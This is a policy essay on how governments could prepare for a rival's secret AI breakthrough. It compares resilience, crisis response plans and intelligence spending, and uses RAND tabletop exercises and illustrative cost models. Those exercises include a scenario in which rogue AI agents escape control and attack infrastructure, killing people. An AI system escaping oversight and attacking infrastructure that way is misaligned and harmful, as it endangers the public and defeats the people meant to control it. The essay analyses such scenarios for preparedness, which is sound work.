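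Jackson makes an economic case for resilience. He expects accidents and misuse to become a regular cost of using AI, so a country that wins the race to advanced AI could still fall behind one that handles the damage better. In his illustration, a runner-up starts later but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. If both gain *b* a year from AI, the winner loses *c* a year to incidents and the runner-up starts *T* years later, the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's after

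t = T × (b − 0.95c) / 0.05c

With b = 100, c = 90 and a two-year delay, it takes about six and a half years. If c is only 50, it takes 42 years. The advantage is therefore large only when incidents cancel out most of the benefit, and Jackson agrees that resilience matters less in milder futures. His numbers are hypothetical, and he is writing about all kinds of AI incidents, including attacks by hostile states. He also points out that these measures mostly work without anyone establishing who or what caused the damage, which is especially relevant to the hidden rival.

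### Faster attackers and reluctant owners

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a warning from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. Writing patches faster could therefore make anyone who is slow to install them less safe, at least for a few weeks. Automatic updates reduce the delay, but a hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it on a ventilator.

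An intelligent attacker will also look for whatever the defenders left open. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress defended American transport against an AI agent playing Beijing. As they strengthened ports and railways, the agent moved on to the software that schedules cargo. The result is only suggestive, because each side had a fixed number of tokens to divide among ten targets, which favours an attacker who can concentrate. It still lends some support to measures that help wherever the attack lands, such as the unalterable backups and manual procedures that CSIS recommends for companies that support military transport.

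Private companies own most American infrastructure, and each pays for its own defences but shares the benefit with others. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem. Suppose a firm and its 20 business partners each have a 5% yearly chance of a serious breach, and any breach spreads to all of them. The firm's total risk is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. If only that firm cuts its own chance to 1%, its total risk falls only to about 65%, so a sensible manager might not spend the money. If all 21 firms cut theirs to 1%, it falls to 19%.

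Common rules are more useful here than advice. Governments can write security conditions into contracts and grants, as CSIS proposes, or change liability and insurance so that careless firms pay for the damage they cause others. China's state-owned grid companies are easier to command, but a central order can also lead them all to install the same flawed software.

Defenders may still prepare for the wrong thing. Generous and colleagues note a long-standing reluctance to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear, and the reluctance is reasonable when the protection has only one use. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* recommends "no regret" investments, which are useful even if the feared danger never comes. Isolated backups also protect against fires, respirators against ordinary pandemics, and manual controls against faulty updates. Measures aimed at one imagined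 AI weapon are a much riskier investment. Some surprises would defeat all of these measures. If a rival's AI learned to track missile submarines, patching and stockpiling would not hide them again.

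## Response plans and what crisis exercises show

When a surprise gets past a country's standing defences, officials have to work out what has happened and act on it, perhaps within hours. The capacity to respond consists of people on call, legal authority to give orders, teams that can analyse an unfamiliar attack, and written plans. An isolated backup protects a hospital even if nobody in government notices the attack, whereas a response team can't help until someone calls it. But the same team could deal with a cyberattack, a runaway AI system or a danger nobody had thought of.

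### Policy made in a crisis

Joel Predd expects crises to shape much of AI policy, as he argues in *Riding the Coming Wave* (2025). Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues restate his argument in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). AGI could have very large effects, but nobody can say what form they will take, so governments will probably make policy mainly in response to particular incidents rather than in advance. Writing contingency plans now would still give them more options when an incident comes. Chorev and Predd add that some ideas that look infeasible or unnecessary today will seem urgent and obvious in hindsight.

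Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that crises seldom produce new ways of governing and more often lead governments to rapidly use existing ones. The plans that exist when a crisis begins may therefore have a large influence, even if they are bad. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years.

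Predd may be too pessimistic about acting in advance, since the EU adopted its AI Act without waiting for a disaster. But the Act does not include instructions for ministers on what to do immediately after an attack.

### The Day After exercises

RAND studies such crises with tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary emergency. It first used the method, known as "The Day After", in studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version in which security officials and telecoms executives faced simulated attacks on computer networks.

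The AI version lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players, so RAND can easily repeat it with different groups. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they reconsider their recommendations. Notetakers record which questions the decisions depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

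Rich Girven, who works on these exercises, says RAND ran 52 of them in the first year or so, using nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that RAND Europe, UK AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila also used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

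| Exercise | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. |
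| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. |
| European exercise | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Then a competitor with the same abilities appears as an open-weight model. |

None of these crises begins with a rival's secret model. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, in which American intelligence gives the players strategic warning. The scenario's second turn would look more like a capability jump to officials in Beijing, who would suddenly hear that an American company had reached AGI. Robot Insurgency comes closer to testing plans that don't rely on warning, because the players learn of the danger only after people have died.

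### Finding out who did it

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted above all to know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

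Suppose only China or a rogue AI could be responsible, and the three possible responses would lead to these amounts of harm. The figures are invented.

| Response | Harm if China did it | Harm if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 20 |
| Only defend at home | 40 | 40 |

If p is the probability that China did it, confronting China leads to an average harm of 100 − 80p, cooperating leads to 20 + 60p, and defending at home leads to 40. Defending at home is therefore the best choice when p is between one third and three quarters. At even odds, knowing the culprit could reduce the average harm from 40 to 20, so reliable attribution would be worth 20 units, though less if it took a long time.

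The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. Isolating data centres fits the label less well, since isolating a healthy one would cut off all its customers.

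The players waited a week for an answer about who was responsible, but a real government may have to wait longer. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures in less than a month. But the American government took four months to formally blame Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusions, which came to light in December 2020, and nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Officials may have known earlier than they said. Still, a government whose plan begins with naming the attacker could have nothing to do in the first days.

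### Finding out what the AI can do

Players also wanted a quick technical assessment of the AI involved. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether China could reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company had really reached it. In the European exercise, officials had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Their imaginary government had also funded the developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake.

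In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to capture copies of the rogue agent and study them. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government would need its own team or an arrangement for borrowing one from those companies. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more AI expertise inside government and more war games on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

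Even a good team might need days. CAISI and UK AISI took a week to assess Kimi K3, although they had access to the model and had prepared their tests. After an attack by a hidden model, analysts might have only the malicious software it left behind and the victims' activity logs. Smith and colleagues note that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. A legal or contractual right to see those logs may therefore be as useful as more analysts.

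Companies and officials could plan together to identify what information a response would require and how to determine whether an incident is serious enough to activate it, as Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*.

### Switching things off

In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most exposed, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers 16 sectors, including energy, food and healthcare, so it is too broad to be much help in deciding what to shut down first. European officials had the same problem, because their agencies had no overall assessment of which systems were exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

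Many of the machines come from abroad, so the government would also need foreign manufacturers to cooperate. Some players suggested building shutdown switches into the machines. Others worried about civil rights and security, and an attacker who took over the switches could cause the shutdown that the government feared.

Coordinating a shutdown requires working communications. Players in one run realised that the rogue agent would probably have compromised the telephone networks they were counting on. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer with five years' experience in humanitarian emergencies, also raises this problem and lists trusted communications alongside legal frameworks and standard incident reports.

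European officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Thresholds agreed beforehand might have prevented this delay. They also found international negotiations too slow and wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly. They preferred to give those most at risk specific, practical information rather than broad warnings or silence.

A plan for the first day that met most of these requests could be quite short.

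1. A duty officer calls a named group together over a system that does not rely on public networks.
2. Analysts collect logs from the affected companies under agreements that both sides have already signed.
3. Operators disconnect the most exposed systems, using a list they have practised with.
4. Officials send practical instructions to the organisations most at risk and contact allies.
5. Someone asks the rival government what it knows.
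6. Leaders meet at a fixed hour to decide on any action outside their own country's networks.

Players in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China's cooperation against a rogue AI. The incident channel that the United States and China promised in 2026 could be a first step toward that cooperation.

### When players favoured aggressive action

In Two Moonshots, players who thought AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. They seriously considered some options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China, and their plans would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All the players had the same briefing, so these differences came largely from what they already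 believed about AGI.

Players in Robot Insurgency similarly leaned towards aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

A real attack by a rival with a hidden model would probably combine both pressures. Leaders might believe, on little evidence, that the rival had a decisive lead and was about to strike again. They would be more likely to choose force if a military plan was the only one ready. Preparing several defensive options, along with the legal authority to use them, would let leaders act quickly without ignoring normal procedures or attacking anyone.

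In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the 119 participants in their exercise debated whether AI merely worsens existing biological dangers or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The participants' most urgent request was for better disease surveillance and early warning, although the exercise was about responding to a pandemic that had already begun.

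In two runs of Robot Insurgency, players could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

### What an exercise can establish

Exercises are good at finding gaps, because the organisers learn of a gap even if only one group notices it. If one group in five would notice a particular gap, four runs have a 59% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8⁴), and ten runs have an 89% chance. Compromised telephone networks came up in only one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, so a shorter series could easily have missed the problem.

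These exercises are much weaker evidence of how officials in general would behave. Even if all four groups want the same thing, the true share of similar groups that would want it could be as low as 40%. That calculation also assumes that RAND picked its players at random, but it invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees recommended. A real cabinet might include several people who thought the danger was hype. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

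An exercise also cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the players have to accept the scenario they are given. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a Canadian workshop in March 2025 that took the same approach. Its organisers deliberately included futures that seemed unlikely or extreme, and asked some 30 officials, researchers and business people to consider what would follow if those futures occurred. Anyone who treated such scenarios as representative of the future would greatly overestimate the danger.

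The scripts also limit what exercises can teach about which response would work. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents spread around the world in the second turn no matter what the players recommended in the first. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the scenario with some groups able to attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. This could show how a new capability changes people's decisions, but the designers would still be deciding the consequences. The AI agent in the CSIS exercise could at least react to its opponents' moves. It was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations, though the real Chinese government might behave differently.

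Governments can also find a gap and fail to fix it. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge and could not get enough protective equipment. The department recorded these problems in a draft report in October but had fixed neither when COVID-19 reached the United States three months later. To catch such failures, a government could repeat the exercise a year later with new players and check whether they still ask for the same things.

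## Spending on defences or on better intelligence

A government that expects no warning of a rival's breakthrough can spend more on response teams and well-protected networks, or on spies and analysts who might see the breakthrough coming. Nearly all governments already pay for both, so the choice is mostly about where additional money would do the most good.

### The case on each side

Defences still help if the intelligence agencies miss an attack or a minister ignores their warning. Many of them, such as isolated backups, are also useful in ordinary emergencies, even if no rival ever makes a breakthrough.

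Intelligence usually costs less than defences for any particular threat. If a source revealed that a foreign laboratory's unreleased model was unusually good at attacking one make of industrial controller, a government could replace that controller and leave other devices alone. Without the source, it would have to strengthen all of them a little.

Good intelligence can also prevent panic. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American analysts, helped by satellite photographs, had concluded that the Soviets had only about 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. President Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because they showed that the United States had been building things it did not need.

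The example somewhat overstates the value of intelligence. Photographs can reveal the number of missile launchers but not what an unreleased model can do. The United States also went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist, so accurate information alone did not stop the spending.

### What governments spend

American federal budgets lean heavily towards intelligence. In *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a request for $81.9 billion. The programme pays for the whole of the CIA and for the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* adds a request for $50.0 billion for intelligence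 that serves the armed forces. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes on watching foreign AI.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their networks. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports that CISA's funding would fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion. The size of the cut differs between documents. CyberScoop (2026) found $707 million in one and $361 million in another, possibly because they start from different baselines. Cybersecurity Dive reports a $386 million cut in CISA's own request, which would also eliminate 867 positions and shrink the agency's nationwide force of security advisers.

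AI testing costs very little by comparison. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's latest allocation at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million, partly to analyse leading Chinese models. The requested increase of $17 million is close to what CNAS wanted for its 72-hour assessments.

| Purpose | Budget | Amount |
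|---|---|---|
| American intelligence, national and military | 2027 request | $131.9 billion |
| CISA | 2027 request | About $2.4 billion |
| CAISI | 2027 request | $28 million |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 plan | £60 million |

The intelligence requests come to about $15 million an hour, which is equal to CAISI's current allocation every 40 minutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) estimates that allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The article also reports that CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, although its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared as recently as September.

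Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. It says this is enough to maintain current operations. Those operations may not be enough if models keep improving. In its 2021 spending review, the British government promised £2.6 billion over three years for cyber security and for replacing old government computer systems.

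These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because companies pay for most network defence. The research firm Gartner put worldwide spending on information security at $213 billion in 2025. The intelligence agencies' budgets also pay for monitoring wars and terrorists.

The American requests may also change. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that Congress is still negotiating and that its stopgap funding law expires on December 11. A bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

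### A model with invented numbers

A small model can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of making a capability jump that would do 1,000 units of harm, so that the average loss is 100 units a year. Defences cost 15 units a year and would cut the harm by 30%. Their average net gain is

0.10 × 1,000 × 0.30 − 15 = 15

Intelligence costs 4 units a year. A warning is useful only if the agencies collect the evidence (a chance of 0.6), leaders believe it (0.5) and there is still time to act (0.5). All three happen in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, of jumps. Emergency action then cuts the harm by 60%. Each emergency costs 5 units, and there are also 0.2 false alarms a year, or one every five years. The net gain is

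0.10 × 0.15 × 1,000 × 0.60 − 4 − 5 × (0.2 + 0.10 × 0.15) ≈ 3.9

The result changes a great deal if warnings improve.

| Case | Collected | Believed | In time | Useful warnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% | 3.9 |
| Perfect collection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 9.9 |
| Perfect belief | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% | 12.9 |
| Everything fairly good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% | 25.5 |

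Even with perfect collection, spending on intelligence would do less good than spending on defences, because leaders reject half the warnings and half of the rest come too late. Intelligence would be much the better choice if the chances of detecting a jump, of leaders accepting the warning and of the warning arriving in time were each 0.8. On these figures, it becomes the better choice once about a third of jumps produce a useful warning.

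The table leaves out the cost of the improvements. Perfect collection adds about 6 units a year to the starting gain, so it would not be worth buying at a cost of 10. Improving everything to 0.8 adds about 21.5, which would justify spending much more.

Comparing the net gains of 15 and 3.9 also favours the bigger programme. If a government could buy defences in small amounts, each as effective as the last, 4 units of defences would bring a net gain of 4.0, almost the same as the 3.9 from 4 units of intelligence. In practice, the first units of defences probably do more than the last, and half a spy network may be nearly useless.

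Both investments are worthwhile only if the risk is fairly high. If the yearly chance of a jump were 5%, the defences would only break even and the intelligence would lose about half a unit. But if the same defences also prevented 8 units a year of ordinary cybercrime, they would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a jump was above 2.3%. Intelligence has other uses too, so a full comparison would have to include the additional benefits of both investments.

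### What the invented numbers cannot show

Nobody knows whether a real package of defences would cut the harm from an unknown AI attack by 30% or 3%. Policymakers can use the model to see which assumptions determine whether to spend on defences or on better intelligence, but not to set a budget.

It also assumes that better evidence doesn't make leaders any more willing to believe it. That is doubtful, since Dahl found that specific warnings are the most likely to work. If perfect collection also raised the chance of belief from 0.5 to 0.8, the net gain from intelligence would be 18.8, more than the net gain from defences. The claim that collection alone achieves little therefore depends partly on treating collection and belief as separate. False alarms, however, could make leaders less willing to believe warnings.

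Averages also hide the worst outcomes. With defences alone, a jump causes 700 units of harm. With intelligence alone, it causes 400 units in the 15% of cases where the warning is useful and the full 1,000 in the other 85%. A country that could recover from a loss of 700 but not from one of 1,000 should prefer defences even if average harm were lower with intelligence.

### Proposals for better warning

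The most detailed public plan is in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by SCSP and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The report proposes a three-phase plan in which American and British intelligence agencies would use AI to anticipate wars, coups and other upheavals.

| Phase | Main work | Staff | Cost to set up | Yearly cost |
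|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and standardise data on past and present conflicts | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2 | Build many separate models, whose results analysts compare | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3 | Build one large simulation and run it thousands of times | 400–600 | $520 million to $1.06 billion | $80–120 million |

The figures are rough because they are based on estimates that congressional budget analysts made for new military space organisations. They mostly reflect the cost of staff and facilities, and training the large models in the third phase could cost far more.

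Some of the experts Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI would ever predict the moment a war begins, since wars are rare and leaders can act on impulse. The researchers see more promise in using AI to track the conditions that make conflict likely and to work out what might follow immediately after a shock. They suggest testing a model by giving it only the information analysts had before Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks and seeing what it predicts.

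Their plan covers geopolitical events, and only part of it would carry over to a rival's AI. They want data on tens of thousands of conflicts, but there have been only a handful of capability jumps, too few to train a model on. AI has improved greatly since they wrote in April 2025, but using a better model doesn't make up for the missing data. Working out the consequences after a shock looks easier to transfer. Officials could list the most exposed industries within a day of a surprising model release, without having forecast it.

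Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that policymakers who hear of a danger earlier may decide that it can wait. This could undo much of the benefit of earlier warning. Suppose earlier warnings in the invented model raised the chance of being in time from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowered the chance that leaders would take them seriously from 0.5 to 0.35. The share of useful warnings would rise only from 15% to 17%.

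Congress is considering changes that are more administrative. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a task force to improve warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a three-year trial in which the NSA would share intelligence with frontier AI developers, and a fellowship for intelligence staff to work at technology companies. The committee also wants leading AI companies and researchers to get security clearances faster, or to get one-off permission to see particular secrets.

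The task force would look for an invasion, not an advance in AI, and the exchanges with companies would mostly concern foreign theft, sabotage and misuse of American models. But the exchanges could also help with a problem that DeepSeek R1 exposed: officials had not been talking to researchers often enough. A researcher with a clearance could tell an analyst whether a rumoured Chinese method was plausible, which might help agencies both collect intelligence and decide whether to believe it.

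Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews after a surprise to examine why leaders did not act and what harm their inaction did. Reviews usually focus on why the intelligence agencies failed, which lets policymakers escape blame for ignoring a warning or failing to prepare. The reform would cost little, and it targets whether leaders believe warnings, the step that new satellites and spies do least to improve. But a minister who expects blame for every neglected warning may start reacting to all of them. In the invented model, about one false alarm a year would wipe out the starting gain from intelligence.

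### Uncertainty that money cannot remove

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that states can ever learn enough about each other's AI. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that some of the uncertainty comes from the technology itself and will persist however much governments spend. Like Arnold, he distrusts forecasts based on hardware. He adds that experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and that sudden leaps become more likely as AI does more AI research.

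States are also unsure what their rivals know. Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Because of secrecy, analysts may not know what their own government has learned or built. States also can't be sure how much uncertainty they will face in the future, since a new surveillance method might suddenly reveal a great deal.

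Volt Typhoon is good evidence that intelligence can be years late, but weaker evidence that the ignorance is permanent, because defenders eventually found the hackers. Reducing uncertainty may still be worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate it. In the invented model, Drexler's argument rules out perfect collection, but the chances that a government believes a warning and acts on it fast enough depend mostly on its own habits. If collection stayed at 0.6 and those two chances rose to 0.8, intelligence would bring a net gain of 17.8, still more than defences.

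Drexler also claims that certainty could be dangerous. A state that became confident it was losing the AI race might see a threat to its existence and take extreme measures. His example is a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could destroy the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone. Better intelligence might make such a crisis more likely by giving a state that confidence.

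The missile gap offers some support for this. In October 1961 the American government announced that its nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. This information had reassured American officials, but some historians think that exposing Soviet weakness helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

Drexler concludes that no state can be confident of winning, and that this gives every state a reason to cooperate on verification and defence. This does not quite follow, because leaders who are unsure whether they are winning may also race harder, as Americans did when they feared a missile gap.

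### When each makes the other more useful

In the simplest version of the model, defences and intelligence partly duplicate each other. Once defences have cut the possible harm to 700, there is less harm for a warning to prevent, so adding intelligence gains only 1.2 units instead of 3.9.

But intelligence can also direct defences. If analysts learned which systems rivals were studying, and defenders used this to raise the cut in harm from 30% to 35%, the improvement would be worth 5 units a year. That would be enough to justify the whole intelligence budget of 4, even if the agencies never gave a useful alarm. This may be the best argument for intelligence without strategic warning, since an analyst can say what a rival is interested in without knowing when the rival will succeed.

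Defences can make a timely warning more likely by slowing attackers. An intruder who has to work through several separated networks may need weeks to reach a power station's controls, which gives investigators longer to notice and leaders longer to decide. If the chance that a warning comes in time rose from 0.5 to 0.8, adding intelligence to defences would yield about 5 units instead of 1.2.

Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise want foresight and resilience together. They quote the investor Warren Buffett's remark that predicting rain doesn't count but building arks does. (Noah, of course, had a forecast.)

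### What the money could buy instead

The second phase of the SCSP and Turing plan would cost $240–460 million a year. The lower estimates of the proposed cut to CISA, $361 million and $386 million, fall within that range. Keeping CISA's security advisers would therefore cost Congress roughly as much as a new warning system. The advisers seem the better use of the money because they can help a water company today, whereas the warning system would help only if it gathered its data, it worked, and someone believed its warnings.

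Policymakers hardly need to choose between the cheapest defences and the cheapest improvements to intelligence. One per cent of the American intelligence requests is about $1.3 billion, which would cover CAISI's full request, the most expensive version of the first SCSP and Turing phase, and the largest estimate of the CISA cut, with about $500 million left over. Moving the money would not be easy, since separate congressional subcommittees control the budgets for defence, homeland security and commerce. The intelligence money is also already in use, and a 1% cut might fall on the analysts who follow Chinese AI.

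Skilled people may be scarcer than money. An engineer who can test what a frontier model does to a network could work for CAISI, an intelligence agency, a power company or an AI laboratory, and the laboratory usually pays best. Doubling one agency's budget could just move engineers there from another agency.

A smaller country that cannot afford worldwide intelligence will probably get more from defences, which protect it whoever the attacker is. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that allies share the cost of a warning system, though the partners would first have to reconcile their data laws. An ally that runs the system could also withhold its results from the others.

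### Whether defences alarm rivals

States face a security dilemma when the steps one takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the problem is mildest when rivals can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Respirators and repaired software are easy to recognise as defensive, but a large reserve of AI chips is not, because it could run an attack as well as a defence.

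A purely defensive system can still frighten a rival that relies on retaliation. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Kosygin found this hard to accept because he thought defence was plainly moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. If American networks became almost impossible to attack, China could reason as McNamara did, because the United States could then use its own cyberweapons with less fear of retaliation.

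A fairly small reaction from a rival would cancel the benefit of building defences. In the invented model, the yearly loss with defences is 700 times the yearly chance of a jump, plus the defences' cost of 15. If the build-up frightened a rival into working harder, and so raised the yearly chance of a jump from 10% to a little over 12%, the country would be no better off than if it had built nothing.

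Spending on intelligence can provoke rivals more than spending on defences. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state that breaks into foreign networks to watch for threats looks much like one preparing an attack. If Chinese security staff found American software inside a Chinese AI laboratory, they could not tell whether it was there to read files or to corrupt the next training run. Emergency measures after a secret warning might alarm rivals even more, because they would be sudden and unexplained, whereas a slow build-up of defences in a published budget gives rivals time to ask what it is for.

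Drexler agrees that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another, but he thinks defensive systems can avoid this dilemma if rivals can verify that the systems are defensive. He expects AI to produce provably secure software first, then tools for mutual verification, and finally large numbers of clearly defensive weapons. If he is right about the order, governments will be able to secure their own computers some years before they can prove to each other that their weapons are only for defence.
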